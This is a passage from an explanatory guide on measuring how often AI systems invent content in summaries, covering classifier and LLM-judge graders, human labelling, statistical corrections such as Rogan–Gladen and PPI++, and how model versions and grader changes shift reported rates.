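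According to Tamber and colleagues, the old leaderboard relied on the open version of the grader, so some of its rates may be very low because the grader missed inventions. A later switch to the paid version would tend to raise the rates.

MiniCheck is another classifier, trained on artificial errors that its developers had GPT-4 write. It checks each sentence of a summary against the source, which gives a tester more detail than a single score. Ideally, it would fail the Whitlock sentence on allegations and pass the one on the accountant. Its larger version has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 110 million for HHEM-2.1-Open, and needs a more powerful computer.

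Trained classifiers tend to do best on data similar to their training data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 AI responses in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most hallucinations and raises few false alarms. A detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset scored 0.835 at locating hallucinated passages in RAGTruth's test summaries but only 0.469 on summaries from all sources. Another detector, PsiloQA, got one of its best scores on a dataset in which 91% of the responses contained hallucinations, because it flagged nearly everything. A buyer who saw only that score would be misled, so it helps to ask what data a classifier was trained on and how it scored on other data.

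MiniCheck did better on summaries. It scored 0.737 at identifying faulty sentences, slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, a general model that Huang and Lane simply prompted to find hallucinations. Across all six kinds of task, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 0.691 to MiniCheck's 0.632.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade text. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a simple version in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. In the prompt, they gave the judge the article and the summary, defined a hallucination as information that the article does not support, and asked for a reason and the shortest unsupported passage, or "none" if there was none. If the judge returned a passage, they counted the summary as hallucinated.

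In the Whitlock example, a good judge would output the phrase "following allegations that she misused club funds" with the explanation that the article mentions no allegations. A person can check that in seconds. The tester can also change the definition of invented content by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, for example to allow true background information, whereas a classifier would need new training.

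The same judge may give different verdicts on the same summary, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Some testers therefore run a judge several times. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes combining the results either by counting an error if any run reports it or by taking the majority verdict. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a clean summary in 10% of runs, independently each time. With three runs, the "any run" rule flags 27% of clean summaries and the majority rule flags 3%, but the "any run" rule also catches more real inventions.

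A judge can also change when its developer updates the model. Vectara ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth with the same prompt template as an earlier study, but its figures for precision (the share of flagged summaries that really contain hallucinations) and sensitivity were nearly swapped compared with that study's. Vectara, which sells a rival grader, suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime. A tester should record the exact version of the judge and keep the summaries so that a new judge can regrade them. If the developer withdraws the old version, nobody can fully repeat the original test.

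Some judges may be harsher on the kinds of error that can hurt a named person. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, inserted errors into news summaries and had two small judge models rate them from 1 to 5. Swapped names and reversed meanings got the lowest ratings, 1 or 2, while wrong tenses got a 4. But the researchers analysed only cases in which the error changed the rating, so the results don't show how many swapped names the judges miss.

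### Judges that split the summary into claims

Instead of judging the whole summary at once, a language model can first split it into separate claims and then check each one. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the resulting score as

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims,

and the hallucination score as 1 minus that figure.

The Whitlock summary might become four claims:

1. Whitlock has stepped down as treasurer.
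2. Someone has alleged that she misused club funds.
3. She stepped down after those allegations.
4. An accountant is reviewing the books.

The article supports claims 1 and 4 but not 2 and 3, so the hallucination score is 50%. If the judge had combined claims 2 and 3, the same summary would have scored 33%. Testers who report rates by claim should therefore publish how they divide summaries into claims. A rate by summary is less sensitive to this division, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail the summary.

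Splitting the summary into claims can also introduce errors. If the split turned claim 2 into "Whitlock misused club funds", the judge would check a statement the summary never made. A claim can also look fine alone but be misleading in context. Claim 4 passes, or nearly passes, since the club has asked for a review. But in the summary it follows an accusation and omits that the review is routine, so the review sounds like part of an investigation. A judge that checks claims separately would probably miss this.

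Checking each claim separately shows in detail what was wrong, but it takes more time and money. Vectara reports that one such method, using GPT-4, could take 35 seconds to grade a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.6 seconds for HHEM-2.1 on a home graphics card.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

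A panel can also reduce favouritism, since models tend to rate their own writing more highly. Google's FACTS Grounding therefore uses judges from more than one company. Its first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* lists only two judges for the second version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with slightly different instructions.

Each judge passes or fails the whole response, and a response fails if one informative claim lacks support. FACTS averages the two judges' pass rates, so if GPT-5 failed the Whitlock summary and Gemini passed it, the summary would count as half a pass. The same judges also determine which responses fail to address the request.

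Google chose the new judges by comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. The published percentages work out to 68 responses that people had marked as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of these and wrongly failed 42 of the other 252 responses. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69.

The judges from the first version did much worse at catching errors when Google tested them with the old instructions. GPT-4o caught 20 of the 68, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 10. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human raters on 81% of all responses, the highest figure of any candidate, because it passed almost everything, which produces high agreement when most responses are fine. A grader's plain accuracy can therefore be high even if it hardly ever finds an invention.

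Adding more judges eventually stops helping. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a program to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a particular text, then averaged the scores of the judges it rated most likely to agree. Agreement with the experts peaked at about five to eight judges and then fell slightly. The approach needs human ratings for training, and each extra judge increases the cost.

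### Human readers

Researchers usually treat human judgments as the standard for testing every other grader. A careful reader of the Whitlock summary would mark the allegations and might also object to the sentence on the accountant, because of how it sounds after an accusation. Human graders can explain such judgments and revise them after discussion, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

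Atasoy and colleagues rechecked the human labels in two older collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. In SummEval, a summary counted as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5. In QAGS-C, a majority of three annotators decided on each sentence. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same summaries. Then two people reviewed all 41 disputed cases from QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 from SummEval.

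When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. The two reviewers agreed with each other 88% and 83% of the time, respectively, before discussing their decisions. The original experts evidently made a fair number of mistakes, or at least used a different standard.

The study probably overstates how often the models were right. The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they could see the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, they settled it by a vote that included the models' verdicts. A stricter test would hide the models' answers from the reviewers. A tester who relies on people should still have at least two of them grade the same summaries independently and publish how often they agree.

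### The 2025 comparison

Tamber and colleagues compared automatic graders on four sets of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact contains summaries by older, specialised models. RAGTruth provided news summaries, TofuEval provided meeting summaries, and FaithBench provided the difficult cases that Bao and colleagues collected. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the graders.

| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
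|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck (7B), whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, by claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

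GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when prompted to reason step by step about the whole summary. Splitting summaries into claims lowered GPT-4o's average but slightly raised HHEM's. Most of HHEM's gain came from FaithBench, perhaps because a single claim is easier for a small classifier to assess than a long summary.

On FaithBench, the graders that judged whole summaries scored between 50% and 69%. Disagreements among graders, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, decided which articles went into FaithBench, so the set contains a high share of cases those graders get wrong. The low scores therefore don't show that they are nearly useless on ordinary summaries. Without FaithBench, HHEM's average for whole summaries rises to 70.1% and GPT-4o's to 82.4%, and the gap between them stays about the same.

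The comparison covers only the open version of HHEM. Vectara's own tests suggest that the paid version would do better, but the company has a commercial interest in that result. Its launch announcement for the new leaderboard ends by offering HHEM and a correction tool to companies that want to reduce their hallucination rates. High rates on the leaderboard help sell both products, and the leaderboard's popularity advertises HHEM.

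This doesn't prove that the rates are too high. Vectara has no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another, and its researchers published HHEM's poor results. But the new articles are secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the leaderboard test even if they pay for the grader. Google has a more direct conflict of interest in FACTS Grounding because a Gemini model helps to grade Gemini models, though GPT-5's grades count equally. For both tests, the simplest safeguard would be for independent people to grade a random sample of the summaries.

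### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues proposed a grader of their own, FaithJudge, that makes more use of human work. An ordinary LLM judge gets only the source and the summary. FaithJudge also gets other summaries of the same source in which people have already marked the inventions. It works as follows:

1. Several models summarise the same article.
2. Human annotators mark and label the doubtful passages, as in FaithBench, and note the relevant part of the source.
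3. The tester gives a judge the article, these summaries and all the annotations.
4. The tester adds a new summary of the article, and the judge decides whether it is consistent or hallucinated.

Suppose annotators had already read nine summaries of the Whitlock article, marked "resigned amid an investigation" in one as unwanted, and noted that the review of the books was routine. A judge given these notes would be more likely to catch the invented allegations in the tenth summary. The method probably works because different models tend to make mistakes at the same points in an article.

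FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. The researchers gave the judge model nine annotated summaries, asked it to grade the tenth, and compared its grade with the human label. They repeated this for each summary. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the same model's best result without the annotations. With more annotated examples, the judge caught more hallucinations and lost only a little specificity.

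The 84.0% figure leaves out the benign and questionable summaries. It fell to 77.6% when the researchers included them and counted them as hallucinated. FaithJudge still did much better than o3-mini with the FACTS Grounding prompt, which scored 65.2% on the same task. Some of the remaining errors are the annotators' mistakes, since the researchers found some wrong labels in FaithBench.

FaithJudge also came closer to the human ranking of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and FaithJudge put six of these pairs in a different order from the human annotators. Vectara's HHEM leaderboard differed on 16. This comparison favours FaithJudge because it had human notes on the articles in question, while the leaderboard used a much larger set of articles.

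FaithJudge's reliance on annotations is also its main limitation. It can grade any number of new models on an article, but only after people have annotated other summaries of that article. It couldn't help with the Whitlock complaint unless someone first annotated summaries of her article. Newer models may also make errors that none of the annotated summaries contain.

The choice of judge still has a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. Tamber and colleagues had three models use the FaithJudge method to grade the same 511 responses by o3-mini, which included summaries, answers to questions and business overviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged hallucinations in 29 responses (5.7%), o3-mini in 64 (12.5%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18.4%). There was little sign of favouritism, as o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini's responses above their own. A majority vote of the three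 judges did slightly better than o3-mini alone on summaries and slightly worse on answers to questions. The researchers kept a single judge to save money.

### Judges in 2026

Newer models still make grading errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, again a mixture of summaries, answers and business overviews. Its balanced accuracy was 82.7%. They also tested five decision models, a recent type that picks from a fixed list of verdicts and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. The best, Perplexity Decider, also scored 82.7%. Grading the whole set cost about 9 cents with Perplexity Decider and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol. Perplexity Decider took about a third of a second per response, and GPT-6 Sol took about two seconds.

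The two models had the same score but erred in opposite directions. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% of the hallucinated responses but flagged 28.8% of the clean ones. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses but flagged only 3.2% of the clean ones. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 35% of the responses. At these error rates, GPT-6 Sol would have flagged about 52% of all responses, and Perplexity Decider about 26%.

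GPT-6 Sol may be better than its score suggests. The researchers asked it for a verdict without an explanation, and some of its false alarms could be real hallucinations that the annotators missed, as Atasoy and colleagues found with other models and older labels. Someone would have to reread the disputed responses to find out.

The judges' confidence is only a rough guide to which verdicts need rereading. Across the study's five types of error, GPT-6 Sol's reported confidence was at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. The decision models were less overconfident, so the researchers let the strongest one decide most cases and sent the cases where its confidence was lowest to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth responses to 84.6%, at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost. A majority vote of three decision models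 did worse than the best one alone, because two weaker models could outvote it.

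## Checking the grader and correcting the rate

A grader like GPT-6 Sol, which wrongly flagged 28.8% of clean responses in the test by Liu and colleagues, would report hallucinations in more than a quarter of the summaries from a system that never invented anything. The share of flagged summaries therefore mixes the system's errors with the grader's. With a few hundred human labels, a tester can estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct the rate:

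1. Draw a random sample of the summaries in the test.
2. Have people label each one as clean or invented without seeing the grader's verdict.
3. Work out the grader's sensitivity (how often it caught inventions) and specificity (how often it passed clean summaries).
4. Use both figures to correct the rate for the whole test.
5. Publish a margin of error that covers the choice of documents and the grader's mistakes.

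A tester who labels only the flagged summaries can't find out what the grader missed. The tester should also use labels that played no part in developing the grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even casually adjusting a grader's prompt after looking at its disagreements with people makes the grader look more accurate on those items than it is.

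### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Let *r* be the true invention rate. The grader flags two groups of summaries: those with inventions that it catches, and clean ones that it flags by mistake. So

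observed rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for *r* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator is the observed rate minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator, Youden's J, is the rate at which the grader flags summaries with inventions minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

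Tamber and colleagues published the counts needed to try this on FaithJudge, their judge, which reads human notes on other summaries of the same article. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted inventions, a sensitivity of 81.3%. It also flagged 27 of the 203 clean summaries, a false-alarm rate of 13.3%, so its specificity was 86.7% and J was 0.68.

| Observed rate | Calculation | Corrected rate |
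|---|---|---|
| 30% | (30 − 13.3) / 0.68 | about 25% |
| 20% | (20 − 13.3) / 0.68 | about 10% |
| 10% | (10 − 13.3) / 0.68 | below zero |

A rate can't be negative, so the last row means false alarms alone could account for everything the grader flagged, and the tester can't tell the true rate from zero. This can happen in practice. FaithJudge flagged 12.5% of o3-mini's responses, which is less than the false-alarm rate above, although the judge may have raised fewer false alarms on that more varied set.

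The same grader can make one rate too low and another too high. About 66% of the 599 summaries in the FaithJudge counts had unwanted inventions, and FaithJudge flagged 58%. On a test with a true rate of 10%, it would flag about 20%, because false alarms would outnumber the inventions it missed. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 42%, and above that FaithJudge flags too few summaries.

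Correcting the rate can look unnecessary when a grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. Its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%. The classifier was wrong fairly often, but its two kinds of error happened to nearly balance at that rate.

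The corrected rate also depends on what the tester counts as an invention. The calculation for FaithJudge leaves out 84 benign summaries, of which FaithJudge flagged 34, and 67 questionable ones, of which it flagged 38. If the tester counts both groups as clean, the false-alarm rate rises to 28.0%, and an observed rate of 30% is corrected to about 4%. If the tester counts both as containing inventions, sensitivity falls to 72.0%, and the same observed rate is corrected to about 28%. FaithBench probably has an unusually high share of doubtful summaries, so the range would be narrower on most tests. But the human labels still have to follow the same definition as the published rate.

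### The margin of error

Most published margins cover only the choice of documents. If a grader flags 10% of 7,700 summaries, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 7,700) = 0.7 percentage points.

If the tester drew another 7,700 articles from the same pool, the flagged share would usually fall within this range. The range doesn't measure whether the flags are right, and a larger test would repeat the same grading mistakes on more summaries.

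Lee and colleagues' interval adds the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, since the tester has estimated both from a limited number of labels. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *r*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J²,

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of summaries in the test, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled summaries that were clean and invented. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of this.

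Suppose FaithJudge flagged 20% of 7,700 summaries. The corrected rate would be about 10%, but the true rate could be from about 4% to 16%. About 95% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 203 clean summaries. Labelling more clean summaries would therefore narrow the range far more than adding articles to the test.

Lee and colleagues simulated a test of 1,000 answers with 200 labelled ones and a judge that marked 90% of correct answers as correct and 70% of wrong ones as wrong. They repeated it 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracy levels. At all but a few levels, the ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

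### Error rates from other documents

The 6-point margin holds only if FaithJudge makes mistakes as often on the new documents as it did on FaithBench. That is doubtful, because FaithBench consists of deliberately difficult cases. On ordinary articles, FaithJudge would probably catch more inventions and raise fewer false alarms. If its specificity were 95% instead of 86.7%, an observed rate of 20% would be corrected to about 20% instead of 10%. The margin does not account for this, so the corrections above show how the formula works but are poor estimates for any other test.

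Sensitivity can also vary between kinds of invention. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a detector of invented figures with the consensus of human readers. The detector missed only 1.1% of the most obvious inventions but 46.6% of a subtler kind, mostly unsupported amounts such as "3.3 billion". The measured rate would be too low for a system that mainly made the subtler errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem in question answering, where a detector's overall score changes with each model's mix of hallucinations, even if it detects any given type equally well across models.

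The important figure for Whitlock would be the grader's sensitivity to false accusations, which could be much higher or lower than its 81% average across error types.

The safest approach is to draw the labelled sample from the test itself, separately for each model. If the tester also wants to examine difficult cases, those need their own weight in the calculation. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), two automatic judges disagreed on 11 of 300 claims. An expert check covered all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289. The researchers calculated an error rate for each group and weighted it by the group's share of the 300 claims. Treating the 100 checked claims as one random sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

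### When the observed rate is very low

The maker of the system that summarised the Whitlock article advertises an invention rate of 2%. Suppose its grader catches 40% of inventions, slightly more than the open version of HHEM caught in Vectara's tests on news summaries. If the grader never raises false alarms, the true rate is 5%. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean summaries, the true rate is about 2.6%, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the true rate could be zero. The tester would need around 1,500 labelled clean summaries to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

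*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more extreme case, an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but because it misses so many defects, that result puts no useful upper limit on the true rate.

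When flags are rare, a better approach is to read all of them and a random sample of the summaries that passed. A 2% rate on 7,700 summaries means 154 flags, which two people could read in a few days. Suppose 100 of them are real inventions. The readers then check 500 of the 7,546 summaries that passed and find inventions in five, or 1%. That suggests the grader missed about 75 in the whole test, which brings the estimated total to 175 and the estimated true rate to 2.3%. With only five cases in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be from 25 to 175, which puts the true rate between about 1.6% and 3.6%. This range is still much more informative than the original 2%, and it does not rely on error rates from other documents.

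### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic verdicts in a different way. It measures the gap between the grader and people on a random sample and uses that gap to adjust the rate for the whole test:

1. The grader checks all 7,700 summaries and flags 20%.
2. People label a random 300 of them and find inventions in 33, or 11%.
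3. The grader flagged 63 of the same 300, or 21%, which is 10 points too many.
4. Subtracting 10 points from the 20% for the whole test gives 10%.

We can also start from the human rate of 11%. The grader flagged slightly more of the sample than of the whole test, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more inventions than usual. The method therefore lowers the estimate by one percentage point.

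A refinement called PPI++ limits how much the grader can move the estimate. In Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the formula is

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the whole test − grader's rate in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how strongly the grader's verdicts correlate with the human labels. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Here, a grader with FaithJudge's error rates would get a weight of about 0.38, which would give an estimate of 10.6%.

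The weight makes a considerable difference. The table gives the 95% margins for a true rate of 10%, a test of 7,700 summaries, 300 random labels and a grader with FaithJudge's error rates.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.9 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±4.1 points |
| Human labels alone, ignoring the grader | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.9 points |

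With this grader, the first two methods give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. The grader's false alarms outnumber the real inventions, and both methods add that noise to the estimate. PPI++ weights the grader's verdicts so that they improve precision slightly, as if people had labelled about 400 summaries instead of 300.

Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than an estimate from human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

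Researchers disagree about which correction is better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out when prediction-powered methods are more precise. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled documents have a different invention rate from the test, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's experiments suggest that this condition often fails. A tester who can label a random sample of the test should probably use PPI++ or report the rate from the human labels. Rogan–Gladen is more useful for assessing a published rate when only the grader's error rates are available.

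Prediction-powered inference also depends on random sampling. The standard version does not apply if the tester uses earlier results to choose which summaries to label next, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions for some such designs.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, which is far too few when inventions are rare. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no inventions. Arawjo also suggests using the squared correlation between a grader's verdicts and the human labels to test whether the grader is worth using. The target is at least 0.4, and below 0.2 the grader adds almost nothing. FaithJudge scores 0.43 on the FaithBench counts, but with the same error rates it would score only 0.26 on a test where 10% of summaries had inventions.

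Even when a grader agrees closely with people, its results still need correction. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. In Arawjo's simulations, a grader with a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect, still produced a false difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, compared with the usual target of 5%. A small consistent bias barely lowers agreement, but with enough summaries it looks like a real difference between systems.

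Reporting practice lags behind these methods. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo and Fiedler both offer checklists of what to report. Together, the checklists cover the judge's exact version and prompt, how the tester chose and labelled the sample, the judge's error rates, the correction method and a margin of error. A reader who has only a headline rate can use them to ask for the missing details.

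### Errors in the human labels

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but people miss inventions too. After Atasoy and colleagues reviewed disputed labels, the share of summaries marked as hallucinated rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C.

The reviewers sometimes overruled the models. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the other labels, they sided with it in only 8% of the QAGS-C cases and 30% of the SummEval cases. When Gemini 2.5 Flash alone disagreed, they sided with it about three-quarters of the time. They reviewed only disputed summaries, so a summary stayed labeled as clean if the original annotators and both models had missed its invented content.

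Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest one reason why people miss invented content. A summary usually counts as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but they suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary tend to pass it if the source supports most of the sentences.

To test this, they had five small and medium-sized language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four human-labelled collections. They compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and with its average sentence score. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest score for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

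The models also made mistakes, disagreeing with a human check on between 10% and 29% of sentences. So the researchers looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. One annotator reread up to 25 of them from each collection and agreed with the models on 61 of the 78 sentences that all five had flagged. The check was small, and some of the errors were stray website text, but it shows that the human labels contain real mistakes.

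Annotators with this habit would pass a summary with nine accurate sentences and one invented accusation. Asking them to label each sentence separately should help, although Zhang and colleagues also found that people had passed some sentences that contained an unsupported claim.

Label errors can have a large effect on a corrected rate. If a strict grader catches an invention that the annotators missed, the tester records a false alarm, and the grader's specificity looks worse than it is. Suppose that 10 of FaithJudge's 27 false alarms were really inventions. Correcting those 10 labels, out of 599, would raise its specificity to 91.2%, and an observed rate of 20% would then correct to about 15% instead of 10%. Tamber and colleagues do not say how many of FaithBench's labels they found to be wrong.

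### Judges that favour related models

A grader's error rates may also depend on which model wrote the summaries. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same family. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower.

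A model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with an independent standard of quality and counts only the excess over that standard as bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same problem for panels of judges that grade models from their own families.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) is more relevant to measuring invented content because its judges compared summaries. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, served as both writer and judge. It showed no detectable preference for its own work, though the study could have missed a small effect. Differences in taste between judges were much larger. GPT-4o-mini rated one Qwen model's summaries 13 to 16 points above the judges' consensus, while GPT-OSS-120b rated them 10 to 15 points below it.

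In most of this research, graders choose the better of two or more responses, which leaves more room for taste than checking whether a source supports a claim. If favouritism does affect a test for invented content, the grader will have lower sensitivity or raise fewer false alarms on the favoured model's summaries. A tester with human labels for each model's summaries can check for this directly and correct each model's rate separately.

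### Sound rankings with wrong rates

Rankings of models can stay much the same despite grading errors that make the measured rates useless. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on conversations such as meetings, interviews and medical consultations. Three different judges checked 300 summaries from each model. Their balanced accuracy on a set of human-labelled facts ranged from 80.5% to 87.1%, yet their rankings of the models for faithfulness correlated strongly. This is fairly good evidence, because the models' scores were close together. In the main test, the source supported between 91.0% and 96.4% of the facts in their summaries.

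The Rogan–Gladen equation shows how this can happen. If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the observed rate is a fixed false-alarm rate plus a fixed multiple of the true rate, so a model that invents more will always have a higher observed rate. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider, which Liu and colleagues found equally accurate overall, show how far the rates from two graders can still differ.

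| True invention rate | GPT-6 Sol would flag | Perplexity Decider would flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 20% | 42% | 16% |

Both graders ranked the three systems correctly. But GPT-6 Sol's figures are far too high, and they make the worst system look only about a third worse than the best, when it invents content four times as often. Perplexity Decider is almost exactly right at 10%, because its misses and false alarms cancel out there. Liu and colleagues report the difference between the flagged share and the true share alongside balanced accuracy, which makes this kind of error easier to spot.

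The ranking can still be wrong if the grader's error rates differ between models. Fiedler had two judges mark answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers, and their raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

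Small gaps between models are especially unreliable. On mathematics questions, the same two models were practically tied, but the raw scores still gave Qwen a lead of about 4 points that looked statistically sound. Given Zhou and colleagues' result, it is reasonable to trust a large gap when several judges agree on the ranking. To trust a gap of a few points, the tester would need human labels for both models.

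## Comparing model versions and dates

The maker's 2% may come from a different version of the system than the one that summarised the Whitlock article. A tester measures a rate by running one version of a model, with a particular prompt and settings, on a fixed set of documents, then scoring the summaries with one version of a grader. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name, so a reported rate needs the test date as well as the product name.

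### Same name, different model

Developers call a hosted model by name, and the company that runs it decides which version responds. Vectara tested three DeepSeek models on its old articles through the same name, deepseek-chat. DeepSeek-V2.5 invented content in 2.4% of its summaries, V3 in 3.9%, and a later update of V3 in 8.0%. The invention rate of an app that used deepseek-chat throughout could have more than tripled without any change to the app's code.

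Some names include a date, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and refer to one fixed version. Others, such as gpt-4o or mistral-large-latest, can point to a new version at any time. Vectara's list contains both kinds. The version that a row in its table refers to can also change. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (January 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated about 3% of the time on Vectara's leaderboard. The August 2025 table also has a row for GPT-4 Turbo, but it refers to a version from April 2024, so the two figures are for different versions.

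A model's settings also affect its results. On the old articles, GPT-5 invented content more than three times as often with minimal reasoning effort as with high effort. Vectara set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0, the least random setting. A chat product may use a higher temperature, so one reader could get a summary with no invented content while another gets an invented allegation from the same article.

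A product adds its own instructions to the model and may choose between models for each request, so users often can't tell what produced a summary. Product names also change. For example, Google merged Bard into Gemini, and that change became an issue in the defamation case Starbuck v. Google.

### The same summaries under a new grader

Vectara's old leaderboard shows how much a rate can depend on the grader. Vectara published its first table in November 2023 using the first version of HHEM, and by August 2025 it was using HHEM-2.1.

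| Model | November 2023, first HHEM | August 2025, HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by 40% between the two tables, and Llama's doubled. Each model's answer rate and average summary length are exactly the same in both tables, so Vectara almost certainly regraded the old summaries rather than collecting new ones.

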